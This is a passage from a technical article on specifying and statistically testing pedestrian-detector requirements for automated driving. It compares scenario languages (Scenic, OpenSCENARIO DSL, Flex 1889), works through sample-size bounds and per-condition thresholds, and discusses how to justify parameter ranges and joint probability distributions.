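A requirement that includes a failure rate also depends on how a tool chooses values within the constraints, which version 2.2.0 does not specify. According to ASAM's *Introduction* (2026), tools can generate variants within the constraints, but this version defines no built-in distribution function for parameter values. ASAM's annex *Parameter distributions* puts the implementation of random distributions outside the scope of the version.

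The omission fits the way ASAM designed the language. The semantics chapter of version 2.0.0 allows any execution method that produces accepted traces, because some users need only one example of a scenario, others need a representative variety, and others want to reach a coverage goal as quickly as possible.

We can calculate the consequence for the fragment above using a hypothetical detector that misses every pedestrian when r exceeds 0.5 and finds all the others. Four tools could run the file as follows, each producing only runs that the file accepts.

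| How the tool chooses values | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|
| Draws distance and rain evenly, discards forbidden pairs | 35% |
| Draws rain evenly, then a permitted distance | 50% |
| Draws distance evenly, then a permitted rain intensity | 24% |
| Gives each reachable combination in line 9 the same number of runs | 38% |

The 24% comes from averaging over distance. Up to 20 metres, any rain is allowed and half of it is heavy. Between 20 and 35 metres, the most rain allowed is (50 − d)/30, so the heavy share is 1 − 15/(50 − d), which falls from a half to zero. Beyond 35 metres there is no heavy rain. The average is

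(10 × 0.5 + 15 − 15 ln 2) / 40 ≈ 0.24.

If the requirement allowed 30% misses, the detector would pass with the tool that draws distance before rain and fail with the other three, even though nobody had broken the standard.

The last row also shows why runs chosen for coverage give poor statistics. Pairs with a distance over 40 metres and r between 0.25 and 0.5 make up about 0.4% of permitted pairs. A tool that drew pairs evenly would need about 1,200 runs on average to produce five of them. A tool that targets the coverage goal needs only five runs, but those five then make up nearly 8% of its 65 runs.

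An engineer can work around the gap by connecting a constraint to an external function. ASAM's annex shows how to do this, for instance with a C++ function that returns a normally distributed speed. The probabilities are then in code outside the scenario file, and the function's result can conflict with other constraints. If a function returned a distance of 45 metres when r was already 0.8, the tool could draw the distance again, change the rain or report a contradiction. Each choice leads to a different distribution, and the annex's examples do not show which is right. ASAM's older XML format for scenarios supports random distributions, which an engineer puts in a separate file, as ASAM's *Parameter value distribution file* explains. But that format is designed for precise, predictable scenarios rather than abstract ones.

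### Tools that run OpenSCENARIO DSL

Tools differ in more than the numbers they choose. RoadLogic, which Bartocci and colleagues present as the first open-source program to generate simulations from OpenSCENARIO DSL, handles only part of the language. It uses a logic solver to make a rough plan for each vehicle and a motion planner to turn that plan into driving. A monitor then checks the resulting trace against the original file. RoadLogic assumes that every vehicle starts from a standstill. It also requires a driving car to keep moving forward, so it would reject the reversing car that ASAM's example allows.

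Gamage and Gamage (2026), in *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA*, instead translated files directly into fixed decision rules for the CARLA simulator. Their compiler can set rain and fog, but they list probabilistic weather as a future feature. Other tools might also treat `one_of` differently. In their example, a `one_of` block contains two items, driving at a set speed and waiting until the gap to another vehicle shrinks. The compiler starts both and ends the block when either finishes, so the car drives until the gap shrinks. ASAM's semantics chapter defines `one_of` as a set of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Under that definition, another tool could choose only the driving and end it at any moment.

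In 2025, Neurohr and colleagues wrote that vendors' sampling methods for the language had not yet appeared. Open-source tools now exist, but a team that wants the same results from two of them will have to check that both interpret each construct in the file the same way.

### Moving a Scenic program to another simulator

Scenic avoids the problem of the missing distribution, but its programs are not fully portable either. The best recent evidence is *VAST* (Ito and Azumi, September 2026), a toolchain for running Scenic 3.0 programs with Autoware, an open-source driving system, in its simulator AWSIM. Scenic had no direct connection to Autoware or AWSIM.

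Scenic reads road maps in the OpenDRIVE format, while Autoware and AWSIM use Lanelet2, so Ito and Azumi wrote a module that converts Lanelet2 lanes into the regions Scenic uses, such as `road`, `intersection` and `crosswalk`. They also added a Scenic interpreter to Autoware's test software, which until then accepted only ASAM's XML format. In the combined system, the simulator advances one time step only when Scenic triggers it. Scenic sets the car's starting point and destination, and Autoware does all the driving.

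A scenario author can therefore keep standard Scenic syntax, but the new module determines where `road` ends, and so which pedestrian placements Scenic rejects. Rain would still have to be linked separately to the simulator's weather. A team that moves a requirement to a new simulator should draw a few thousand scenes on both systems and compare the rejection rates and the spread of each quantity. This takes little time, since drawing a scene in VAST took less than 0.1 seconds, whereas simulating one took about 100 to 155 seconds.

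An experiment by Ito and Azumi shows how strongly a program's distribution affects a real driving system. They tested Autoware at a junction with blind corners. When they placed the other vehicle anywhere on its approach lane and released it after a random delay, Autoware passed 56% of 25 runs. When they placed it near the junction and released it as Autoware's car approached, the pass rate fell to 20%. The percentages are rough with so few runs, but the change is large and came entirely from the scenario.

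### Structured English for reviewers

Ito and Azumi consider Scenic easier to read and learn than OpenSCENARIO DSL because it builds on Python, but they report no test of this with readers. The comparison hardly matters to a road-safety official who has never programmed. BSI wrote Flex 1889 for such readers. Version 2.0, dated September 2023, defines a structured natural language for test scenarios (BSI, 2023). BSI's *formalised natural language description of scenarios for automated driving systems specification* lists regulators, type-approval authorities and safety engineers who do not code among its intended users.

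Flex 1889 covers only automated driving at Level 3 and above, where the car drives itself under certain conditions without constant supervision. It does not cover an emergency-braking system that assists a human driver. BSI also excludes the processes needed to assess or approve a system as safe, so a description in this language is not by itself a requirement.

Two hand-written versions of a scenario, one in English and one in code, will eventually stop matching because somebody will update only one. Generating the English from the stored scenario reduces this risk. Safety Pool's *generate flex1889* describes a button that generates the English for any scenario in the Safety Pool database.

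### Matching the language to the requirement

| | Scenic 3 | OpenSCENARIO DSL 2.2.0 | BSI Flex 1889 v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it defines exactly | A distribution over scenes; full runs also depend on the simulator | A set of accepted runs | A common wording; numbers need separate definitions |
| Readability for domain experts | Needs some Python | States intentions, but is still code | Written for them |
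| Tools and simulators | Works with CARLA and several others; Autoware through VAST | Commercial tools and a few recent open-source ones | Safety Pool can generate descriptions |
| Probabilities | Built in | Through external code | Best left to an accompanying program |

OpenSCENARIO DSL is a good fit for a worst-case requirement, which says the detector must succeed in every permitted run. A single permitted run in which the detector fails is enough to show that it doesn't meet the requirement, however the tool chose that run. Passing is weaker evidence because the tool may have missed a failure, so the requirement should also state how thoroughly the tool must search. A team that already uses Scenic can require success in every run its program can produce and ignore the probabilities.

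A statistical requirement, such as a 93% detection rate, needs a language with probabilities built in, such as Scenic. OpenSCENARIO DSL can be used only if the requirement also specifies the external functions, the tool and its version, and the standard file is then a small part of the definition.

Flex 1889 suits the document that a regulator or safety board will read, with a program attached. The requirement must then state which of the two is binding if they conflict. If the requirement includes a percentage, the program must be binding, because the English text does not determine how often conditions such as rain occur.

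## Turning a program into a pass-or-fail requirement

The pedestrian program generates both scenes and runs, but it includes no requirement for the camera. To turn it into a pass-or-fail requirement, an engineer must add a specification of correct behaviour, a threshold, and a confidence level for the evidence. The engineer must also choose a quantifier, which determines whether the specification must hold on average, in every run, or at a set rate in each of several conditions.

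### What counts as a correct run

A specification has to sort every trace into pass or fail. An object detector draws a box around each thing it finds, so its specification must define how closely that box has to match the true one. Fremont and colleagues (2019) used a common measure called intersection over union, which divides the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area the two cover. They counted a result above 0.5 as a detection.

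This rule covers one frame, so a run needs a separate rule. Requiring a detection in every frame would be very strict. A five-second run at ten frames a second has 50 frames, and a detector with a 98% chance of finding the pedestrian in each frame, independent of the other frames, would find them in all 50 in only 36% of runs. The SMIRK rule, which allows at most one miss in five consecutive frames, is more realistic.

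The specification should also limit false alarms, because a detector that reported pedestrians everywhere would never miss one. Misses lower recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, and false alarms lower precision, the share of its reports that are correct. In one of Fremont and colleagues' images, the network reported a single car as three cars, which gives 100% recall and 33.3% precision.

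In ordinary logic, a run in which the pedestrian is never visible automatically meets a specification of the form "if the pedestrian is visible, the detector finds them". If half of all runs were like this, a detector that succeeded in 96% of the others would score 98%. The engineer can avoid inflating the score by excluding those runs from the count and reporting how many there were.

### Average, worst-case and per-condition forms

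Let D be the distribution over traces that the program, the simulator and the vehicle produce together. Let φ be the specification, and let τ ⊨ φ mean that trace τ meets it. The average form of the requirement is

P(τ ⊨ φ) ≥ p, for τ drawn from D.

The left side, the satisfaction probability, depends on how often the program generates each kind of scene, so someone has to justify those frequencies.

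The worst-case form is

τ ⊨ φ, for every τ that can start from a scene in the program's support.

Here only the limits matter, not the weights. If the program can place a pedestrian at 49.9 metres, the detector has to succeed there, however rarely the program does so. Setting p to 100% in the average form gives a slightly weaker requirement. A detector that failed only at exactly 30 metres would still have a satisfaction probability of 100%, because the program has essentially no chance of drawing that value.

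The per-condition form divides the scenes into named regions R₁ to Rₘ and sets a threshold for each:

P(τ ⊨ φ | τ in Rᵢ) ≥ pᵢ, for every i from 1 to m.

Shahbeigi and colleagues proposed this form, and they want the regions together to cover everything the system is meant to handle. The weights between regions no longer affect the result, although the weights inside each region still do. Engineers should define regions by values that Scenic draws before the run starts, such as rain and distance. If a region were defined as "runs in which the car comes within 5 metres of the pedestrian", the car's own driving would affect which runs fell in that region.

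If an attacker can choose some of the values, the requirement needs another quantifier, because the detector must then handle the attacker's best choice.

### Which evidence suits which form

| | Random sampling | Proof covering every trace | Search for counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Can support or refute it, at a stated confidence | Confirms it | Cannot settle it |
| Worst case | One failure refutes it; passes cannot confirm it | Confirms it | One failure refutes it; finding none cannot confirm it |
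| Per condition | Can support or refute each threshold | Confirms any region it covers | Cannot settle a threshold below 100% |

A proof is the strongest evidence, but a proof about the camera has to cover the renderer and the car's motion as well as the neural network. A tester can do without a proof if the program has only a few possible scenes and the simulator always gives the same result from the same start. With five distances and four rain settings, the tester can run all 20 scenes to check whether the worst-case form of the requirement holds in that simulator.

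Search tools look for failures by concentrating on scenes where the detector already does badly. Scenic's documentation points users to one of them, VerifAI, which can search a program's parameters for scenes that violate a specification. This works well against a worst-case requirement, but *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework that combines tests with proofs, points out that such a search gives no probabilistic guarantee. If a search of 1,000 scenes finds 300 failures, the failure rate under the program could still be 0.1%, because the search concentrated on scenes likely to fail. A supplier who searches, finds no failures and reports "1,000 passes out of 1,000" makes the opposite and more dangerous mistake, because those scenes are not a random sample and the statistics below do not apply to them.

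### How many runs a threshold takes

Suppose a tester draws n independent runs and k of them pass. The observed rate k/n could be lucky, so the requirement needs a lower bound that allows for luck. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound at confidence c is the value p_L that solves

Σ C(n, i) · p_Lⁱ · (1 − p_L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 1 − c, summing over i from k to n.

The left side is the chance of getting k or more passes if the true satisfaction probability were p_L. At 99.9% confidence, the tester chooses p_L so that a result this good would occur only once in a thousand tests. Any lower value would make the result less likely. The bound is one-sided because the requirement sets only a minimum. The detector passes if p_L is at least p.

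When every run passes, the sum has a single term:

p_Lⁿ = 1 − c, so p_L = (1 − c)^(1/n).

To show 99.9% at 99.9% confidence without a failure, the tester needs 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.001, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.001 / ln 0.999 ≈ 6,904.3,

or 6,905 runs. At the 100 to 155 seconds per run that Ito and Azumi measured with Autoware, this would take one machine 8 to 12 days. The table gives the number of runs for other targets, again with no failures.

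| Threshold | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 149 | 342 |
| 99% | 299 | 688 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 69,075 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the number of runs required by about 2.3, while cutting the permitted failure rate to a tenth of its value multiplies it by ten.

In one test of a simulated drone, Vin and colleagues recorded 1,752 passes in 1,752 runs, which gives a lower bound of 99.61% on the pass rate at 99.9% confidence. In a test of a car's perception system, they recorded 3,374 passes and 220 failures. The observed pass rate was 93.9%, and the lower bound was 92.55%. Their log for the second test lists another 559 rejected runs, which the calculation leaves out. Excluding them is correct if they fell outside the scenario for reasons unrelated to the car. Counting them as failures would have cut the observed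 rate to 81%, so a reviewer should ask how many runs were rejected and why.

The 99.9% confidence means that if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, at least 99.9% of their bounds would be correct. It does not mean that this particular detector has a 99.9% chance of being good enough.

#### Allowing for failures

A test plan that allows no failures will often reject good detectors. A detector that fails in only 0.01% of runs, a tenth of what a 99.9% threshold permits, would complete 6,905 runs without a failure only about half the time. A plan of about 16,450 runs that permits five failures gives the same assurance, and the same detector would pass it 99% of the time.

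The tester has to choose the plan before starting. A detector whose true rate is exactly 99.9% should have at most a 0.1% chance of passing. If one run in 6,905 fails and the tester then continues to 9,230 runs, the number that would have been enough had the plan allowed one failure from the outset, that chance rises to 0.17%. Each further extension would raise it again. Vin and colleagues fix the number of tests in advance to avoid this problem.

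The runs also have to be independent. Scenic's ordinary sampler draws each run separately, but the frames within a run resemble one another, so 50 frames from one run count as a single trial. A supplier may not try several random seeds and submit the best result. The simplest way to prevent this is for the reviewer to choose the seed after the supplier has delivered the detector.

### How an average hides a weak condition

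With the distance limit in the example program, 35% of scenes have heavy rain. Suppose the detector succeeds in 96% of those runs and in 99.9% of the rest. Its satisfaction probability is

0.35 × 96% + 0.65 × 99.9% ≈ 98.5%.

This passes a 98% threshold, and a random sample of 10,000 runs would usually show this. But the detector fails in 1 in 25 heavy-rain runs, compared with 1 in 1,000 other runs. If heavy rain made up only 1% of scenes, the detector could miss every pedestrian in those scenes and still score 98.9%.

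This detector fails a per-condition requirement with a 98% threshold for heavy rain, whatever the mix of conditions. Such a requirement can still miss a problem within a region. The invented detector from earlier, which misses only pedestrians more than 30 metres away in heavy rain, scores 98.3% overall under the distance limit and 95.2% in heavy rain, so it would fail a 98% threshold for heavy rain but pass a 95% one. If distant pedestrians in heavy rain were a separate region, it would score zero there.

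Each added region requires more runs. Shahbeigi and colleagues' table of camera problems that arise in use, such as scratches and obstructions, has 108 rows. Showing 99.9% at 99.9% confidence in every row would take at least 745,740 runs, and the table covers only one of their five groups of problems. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing the most critical conditions to future work. Until someone has a better method, a requirement should have a few regions based on known hazards, and an engineer can add another when a search finds a cluster of failures.

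### What the first Scenic detector tests found

Fremont and colleagues provided early evidence for reporting results separately. They wrote general programs for scenes with one to four cars, each facing within 10 degrees of the road direction, and rendered the scenes in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. They trained the car detector squeezeDet on 4,000 of these images and tested it on 200 new ones. They then tested the same detector on images from two versions of the programs, one with the time and weather fixed to a sunny noon and the other to a rainy midnight.

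| Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| General mix of times and weather | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Sunny noon | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Rainy midnight | 72.8% | 92.8% |

This detector would have met a requirement of 80% precision on the general mix, even though its precision on rainy nights was about 7 points below that threshold. Recall barely changed, so a requirement that covered only missed cars would not have revealed the problem at midnight, when more than a quarter of the detector's reports were false. In an emergency-braking system, such reports could cause unnecessary braking.

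Narrower programs exposed larger drops. The researchers took the image in which the detector saw one car as three, and varied one feature at a time. Precision was 50.5% when they changed only the background and 80.3% when they changed the car's model and colour instead. Further variations suggested that the detector had trouble with cars close to the camera, which a single average would not have shown. Replacing 10% of the training images with close-up cars raised precision on a general test set from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%.

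These were small experiments on an older network, and they changed darkness and rain together, so the midnight result cannot be attributed to rain alone. The team had traced the game's roads from an overhead picture, and errors in the tracing put cars on pavements in some images. They deleted those images by hand, so the ones they used did not exactly follow the distribution in the code. The sample size would also be a problem for a requirement, because even 200 passes out of 200 would only establish a pass rate of at least 96.6% at 99.9% confidence.

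### A complete requirement for the pedestrian example

The invented requirement below uses the per-condition form. It keeps the distance limit in line 13 of the program but omits the soft requirement in line 14. The 98% threshold and the boundaries between regions are placeholders.

> Under Requirement P-1, runs come from the program `pedestrian_rain.scenic`, with every item in the table below frozen. Scenes fall into four regions, according to whether rain intensity r exceeds 0.5 and whether distance d exceeds 30 metres. In each region, the probability that a run meets specification S shall be at least 98%. The camera takes ten frames a second, and a run meets S if, in every five consecutive frames, the detector finds the pedestrian in at least four and raises false alarms in at most one. The detector finds the pedestrian in a frame if it outputs a box labelled "pedestrian" whose intersection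 over union with the simulator's true box exceeds 0.5. A "pedestrian" box that does not exceed this threshold is a false alarm. After the supplier delivers the detector, the reviewer chooses a seed and draws 1,000 independent runs in each region. A region passes if its one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower bound at 99.9% confidence is at least 98%, which permits at most seven failed runs. The detector passes if all four regions pass. The reviewer reports every run that Scenic rejects or the simulator does not finish.

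The reviewer tests one region by adding a hard requirement such as `require r > 0.5 and d > 30`, which leaves the relative proportions of scenes inside it unchanged. That region makes up only 1.7% of the program's scenes, so 4,000 ordinary runs would include about 67 from it, too few to show 98%. On a straight road, Scenic needs about 96 attempts to find each scene in the region, within its default limit of 2,000.

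The detector that succeeds in 96% of heavy-rain runs would fail this test. If it were equally weak at all distances, it would fail about 40 runs on average in each heavy-rain region, where the limit is seven. Any detector with a success rate below 98% in even one region has at most a 0.1% chance of passing, because it must pass every region. The test can also fail good detectors. A detector with a 99.5% success rate everywhere would pass each region about 87% of the time, but all four only about 57% of the time. If that is too strict, the supplier and reviewer can agree on more runs before the test begins.

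| What to freeze | Value in the example | What could change otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Program | `pedestrian_rain.scenic` and its checksum | The ranges and the mix of weather |
| Language | Scenic 3.1.1 and its checksum | Where a line of code places the pedestrian |
| Libraries | Scenic's CARLA driving model, the list of pedestrian figures, and the code that turns r into weather | The share of children; what heavy rain looks like |
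| Map | A long, straight road with nothing beside it | How often Scenic rejects distant pedestrians; whether anything hides them |
| Simulator | CARLA 0.9.16, its graphics settings and a time step of 0.1 seconds | The images and the car's motion |
| Sampler | Scenic's random sampler, no external parameters, one simulation attempt per scene | Whether the runs follow the program's distribution |
| Specification | The text of S and the code that checks it | Which runs pass |
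| Detector | The network file and its checksum | What the result applies to |

Even a simple placement depends on the version of the language. According to Scenic's release notes, version 3.0 corrected `left of` and related phrases, which had ignored the size of the reference object. In Scenic 2, the equivalent of line 12 would have put the pedestrian 2.25 metres (half the car's length) closer to the car. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists version 3.1.1 with a checksum for each file, so two testers can confirm that they installed the same file. The files have no provenance record, so the checksum does not show which source code they were built from.

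"The latest version of CARLA" would be ambiguous, because the simulator has versions based on two graphics engines, Unreal 4.26 and 5.5, which its developers expected to coexist for the foreseeable future (*release 0.10.0*, 2024). Version 0.10.0 came out in December 2024, and the lower-numbered 0.9.16, for Unreal 4.26, followed in September 2025 (MattRoweEAIF, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*, 2025). Version 0.9.16 added a tool that restyles the simulator's images from a text prompt and can change the weather in them. A tester who switched it on could alter the rain without changing r, so the frozen graphics settings have to specify that it is off.

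The reviewer should also save the failed runs so that the supplier can examine them. Scenic can store a scene compactly by saving only its random values and taking everything else from the program, but later major versions of Scenic may not be able to read the file. Replaying a whole run is less reliable. If the simulator is not deterministic or its settings have changed, the replay can diverge from the original and the failure may not reappear. Comparing the replay with a full history of the original can help detect this, but saving that history makes the files much larger. The original failure should count even if nobody can reproduce it, because otherwise a supplier could rerun each failed scene until it passed.

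## Setting the ranges and probabilities

Requirement P-1 freezes the program for the pedestrian example, but the numbers in that program are invented. A real requirement needs reasons for its numbers. Each line that draws a random value sets both the range of possible values and their probabilities. For example, `d = Range(10, 50)` limits the pedestrian to distances between 10 and 50 metres and makes all those distances equally likely. An engineer can change the range or the probabilities separately, and each often needs its own evidence. The heaviest rain on record in a city could justify the upper end of the rain range, but it doesn't show how many test scenes should have heavy rain.

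| Basis | Support for a range | Support for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Conditions that vehicles or weather stations have recorded | How often they recorded them |
| Expert judgement | Conditions that specialists consider plausible | Their estimates of how often these occur |
| Physical limits | Conditions the system must handle to do its job | Only that impossible combinations have a probability of zero |
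| Human ability | Conditions in which people can still do the task | None |

Expert judgement is the easiest of these to obtain and the hardest to check. Bennaceur and colleagues relied on it when they put 50% fog in scope and extreme fog out of scope. Checking a physical limit takes only arithmetic. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres during a one-second reaction time and another 16 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs about 30 metres to stop. The engineer who wrote line 13 of the program was thinking about what a camera can see, and limited the distance to 20 metres in the heaviest rain. A camera could therefore meet the requirement and still, in a downpour, detect pedestrians too late for the car to stop.

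### Ranges based on what people can see

Testers can use human ability to decide what they can fairly expect of a camera. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, proposed that a change in an image that does not affect a person's decision should not affect a vision system's either. To turn this into a requirement, they had to find out how much change people tolerate.

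They measured change by its visible effect and not by a setting such as brightness, because brightening a dark photograph can reveal a car while brightening a pale one can hide it. They used Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an existing estimate of how much of a picture's visual information survives. For an original image x and an altered image x′, the visual change is

Δᵥ(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′).

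This value is 0 for an intact image and approaches 1 as the image's information disappears. It is also set to 0 when a change is invisible or improves the image.

Hu and colleagues tested eight kinds of image change, including frost, blur and noise, on about 2,000 people online. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then chose between "car" and "not car". There were 1,000 altered images of each kind, with five answers per image. The researchers sorted the images by visual change and looked for the level at which participants' accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For frost, that level was 0.84. They therefore require a network's accuracy on frosted images with a visual change of up to 0.84 to be no lower than its accuracy on the originals. A second requirement covers consistency, meaning whether an altered image gets the same answer as the original,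 and its limit for frost is 0.91.

None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements at 95% confidence. Some lost substantial accuracy, including one that fell from 99.5% to 94.1% with frost. Other failures mainly reflect how strict the test was. The accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, fell by only 0.45 percentage points from 99.53% with added noise, but the statistical margin was about one point, so it could have passed only by scoring more than 100% on the noisy images. A requirement of this kind needs either a small permitted loss or a much larger sample.

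The thresholds apply only to images like those in the experiment. With low-resolution pictures, the accuracy limit for frost dropped from 0.84 to 0.61. The amount of visual change also doesn't measure difficulty consistently across types of distortion, since people tolerated a change of 0.98 from defocusing but only 0.48 from random colour shifts. Simple image measures can fail to predict machine performance too. In *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding people in aerial photographs, two kinds of artificial haze left almost the same contrast, but one detector found 39% of the people under the first kind and 6% under the second.

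The measure does not cover changes in an object's position, so it cannot set the pedestrian's distance limit, but the experiment could. A team could show people simulated images at many distances and rain intensities, and find the greatest distance at which they still recognise the pedestrian at each intensity. The resulting curve could replace the invented limit in line 13. If the curve fell below 30 metres, the car would have to slow down in that rain or not drive in it. But a limit based on human sight excludes the conditions in which drivers fail to see pedestrians, and those may be the reason for fitting the system.

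### Ranges based on recorded data

A fleet's recordings can also supply the range, but simple boundaries around them include combinations of conditions that the fleet never recorded. Suppose a fleet records pedestrians up to 50 metres away in dry weather, but only up to 15 metres away in rain. Separate ranges for distance and rain would include a pedestrian 50 metres away in a downpour. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every recorded point, would include one 30 metres away in moderate rain.

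Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, follow the recorded points more closely. They give each point a bell-shaped zone of influence, which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 further away. If αᵢ(x) is the influence of record i on a new condition x, the combined score is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x)).

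Two records that each have an influence of 0.6 give a score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, so neighbouring records reinforce each other. A condition is in range if its score reaches a threshold. The engineers use held-back records to set this threshold so that the range wrongly excludes at most a chosen share, such as 10%, of new conditions from the same source. If they know that certain conditions do not belong in the range, an algorithm shrinks the zones that cover them.

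The team tested the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system and marked one region of conditions as excluded. The convex hull wrongly admitted 54.7% of test points from that region. The new method admitted 4.2%, and only 0.55% when it had examples from that region. But with the 10% setting, the new method accepted only 59% of the test points within the known operating range of the system's vertical component, and 46% for the horizontal component, because the records did not cover large parts of either range.

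Christensen and colleagues stress that their result reflects where data are dense, not what is safe. The range includes dangerous conditions that the fleet recorded and omits legitimate ones that it never met. For example, a fleet that parks during storms would produce a range without storms. A team can use records to find conditions that its experts forgot, but it should not drop a condition just because no vehicle has recorded it.

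The method removes repeated records before it draws the boundary, so it sets a range but not the probabilities. An engineer who put the boundary into a `require` statement would also change the probabilities inside the boundary, as line 13 did.

### Equal probabilities are also a choice

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the second decision with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its developer has promised 90% accuracy in Germany, and two testers each check this with 1,000 pictures.

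| Test pictures | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Ratio in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The classifier passes the first test and fails the second, although its performance on each animal is the same in both. Only the last row relates to the promise, because Germany has about three dogs for every four cats.

Making all values equally likely, as `Range(0, 1)` does, is still a choice of mix, because the result depends on the scale. Suppose r = 0.5 stands for 2.5 millimetres of rain per hour and r = 1 for 10. Drawing r evenly puts half of all scenes above 2.5 millimetres per hour, whereas drawing the rainfall evenly between 0 and 10 millimetres per hour puts 75% of them there.

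Researchers who compare networks with people face the same choice. Hu and colleagues sampled the settings of each image change uniformly. A follow-up, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), tested 14 kinds of change with 7,718 participants and gave equal weight to every level of visual change instead. No network matched people across the whole range, and the gap was larger than benchmarks with a few preset levels had indicated. Shen, Hu and colleagues note that other weights may suit other uses, such as extra weight on heavy snow for a system in the Arctic.

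A probability also needs a unit, such as driving hours or encounters with pedestrians. If it rains heavily during 10% of driving hours but only half as many pedestrians are out at those times, heavy rain accounts for about 5% of encounters with pedestrians. A requirement about detecting pedestrians should normally use the 5% figure, but a weather service can supply only the 10% figure.

### Completing a joint distribution

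It is fairly easy to find figures for single factors, such as how often it rains, but much harder to find out how often heavy rain, darkness and dense traffic occur together. Wiesbrock's method works from this partial information. It starts with an ontology, a structured list of what can occur in the ODD, with each property divided into classes such as "cold" and "warm". A probabilistically extended ontology adds a probability for every combination of classes. The ontology's author does not have to enter all of these, only the marginal distribution of each factor (how often each class occurs regardless of the other factors) and a description of how the factors depend on one another.

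The dependency can be logical, such as "no snow when it is warm or hot", or functional, such as a curve showing the usual temperature at each time of day. Such a description still leaves many joint distributions possible. For example, with five temperature classes and four precipitation classes, the marginals leave (5 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 12 numbers undetermined. An algorithm fills them in by solving a transport problem, in which it keeps every marginal fixed and finds the joint distribution closest to the author's description.

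Real dependencies are looser than a curve, so the author can add noise. For two factors with numbered classes i and j, the algorithm starts from the weights

exp(−β (i − j)²)

and rescales the rows and columns until the marginals are correct again. A large β ties the factors closely together, and β = 0 makes them independent. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on a railway, where it links the type of line to the sharpness of its curves, among other things. It has the practical advantage that an engineer who splits a class in two can rerun the algorithm instead of rewriting a large table of probabilities.

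### The danger of assuming independence

Scenic draws each random value independently unless the programmer links them, so a program that omits a dependency assumes the values are independent. In one of Wiesbrock's illustrative distributions, it is warm or hot 40% of the time. If snow were independent of temperature, 40% of snowy scenes would be on warm or hot days. A reviewer would notice that quickly, but would find it harder to notice that a realistic and dangerous combination appears too rarely.

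Suppose 30% of scenes are dark and 10% have heavy rain. A hypothetical detector misses 20% of pedestrians in scenes with both conditions and 0.5% in all other scenes. The table shows how its success rate changes as darkness and heavy rain become more strongly correlated, while the overall probability of each stays the same.

| Link between darkness and heavy rain | Scenes with both | Success rate |
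|---|---|---|
| Never occur together | 0% | 99.5% |
| Independent (β = 0) | 3% | 98.9% |
| β = 1 | 7.2% | 98.1% |
| β = 1.5 | 8.6% | 97.8% |
| Heavy rain only in the dark | 10% | 97.6% |

This detector meets a 98% requirement if the two factors are independent but fails it at β = 1.5. Wiesbrock suggests setting β so that the model's correlation matches that in recorded data, which is sensible but again requires records of both factors together.

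The last row of the table is the worst case, because two conditions cannot occur together more often than the rarer one occurs. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) uses this limit, known as the Fréchet–Hoeffding upper bound, for joint safety and security failures in connected vehicles. The possible error from assuming independence grows with each added factor. If 20% of scenes have dense traffic, all three conditions occur together in 0.6% of scenes under independence, but the upper bound is still 10%, about 17 times as many. A winter rush hour can bring all three at once, and Wiesbrock recommends modelling such common causes explicitly. In Scenic, an engineer could draw the season and time of day first and make rain, light and traffic depend on them.

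With enough records, a team can estimate the dependence directly. Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models*, used about 18 million recordings from Mercedes-Benz customers' cars, covering two scenarios in which the vehicle in front brakes. They worked with copulas, functions that describe dependence separately from the marginals:

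f(x₁, …, x_d) = f₁(x₁) · … · f_d(x_d) · c(u₁, …, u_d).

Here f is the joint density, f₁ to f_d are the marginal densities, and each u gives the position, from 0 to 1, of a factor's value within its marginal distribution. If the factors are independent, the copula density c equals 1 everywhere.

Reichenbächer and colleagues compared a simple copula, which allows one overall pattern of dependence, with a mixture that can combine several. The mixture matched the recordings better in both scenarios. The researchers measured the distance between samples and recordings by how much probability would have to move, and how far, to make them match. Samples from the simple copula were about 17% further from the recordings than samples from the mixture in one scenario, and about seven times as far in the other. Both models used the same marginals, so the difference came from the dependence. Even this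 data set could not supply the numbers for the pedestrian program, because the cars sent a report only when their assistance systems detected a critical situation, and the researchers left weather and road conditions to future work.

### When nobody knows the true distribution

The pass or fail result can depend on a single uncertain number. The detector that succeeds in 96% of heavy-rain runs and 99.9% of others scored about 98.5% when heavy rain made up 35% of scenes. If heavy rain made up 50%, with the same detection rates in each condition, it would score

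0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 99.9% = 97.95%

and fail a 98% average requirement. The result changes when heavy rain reaches 48.7% of scenes. Nobody can predict the share of future encounters in heavy rain that precisely, and the share will differ from city to city and from year to year.

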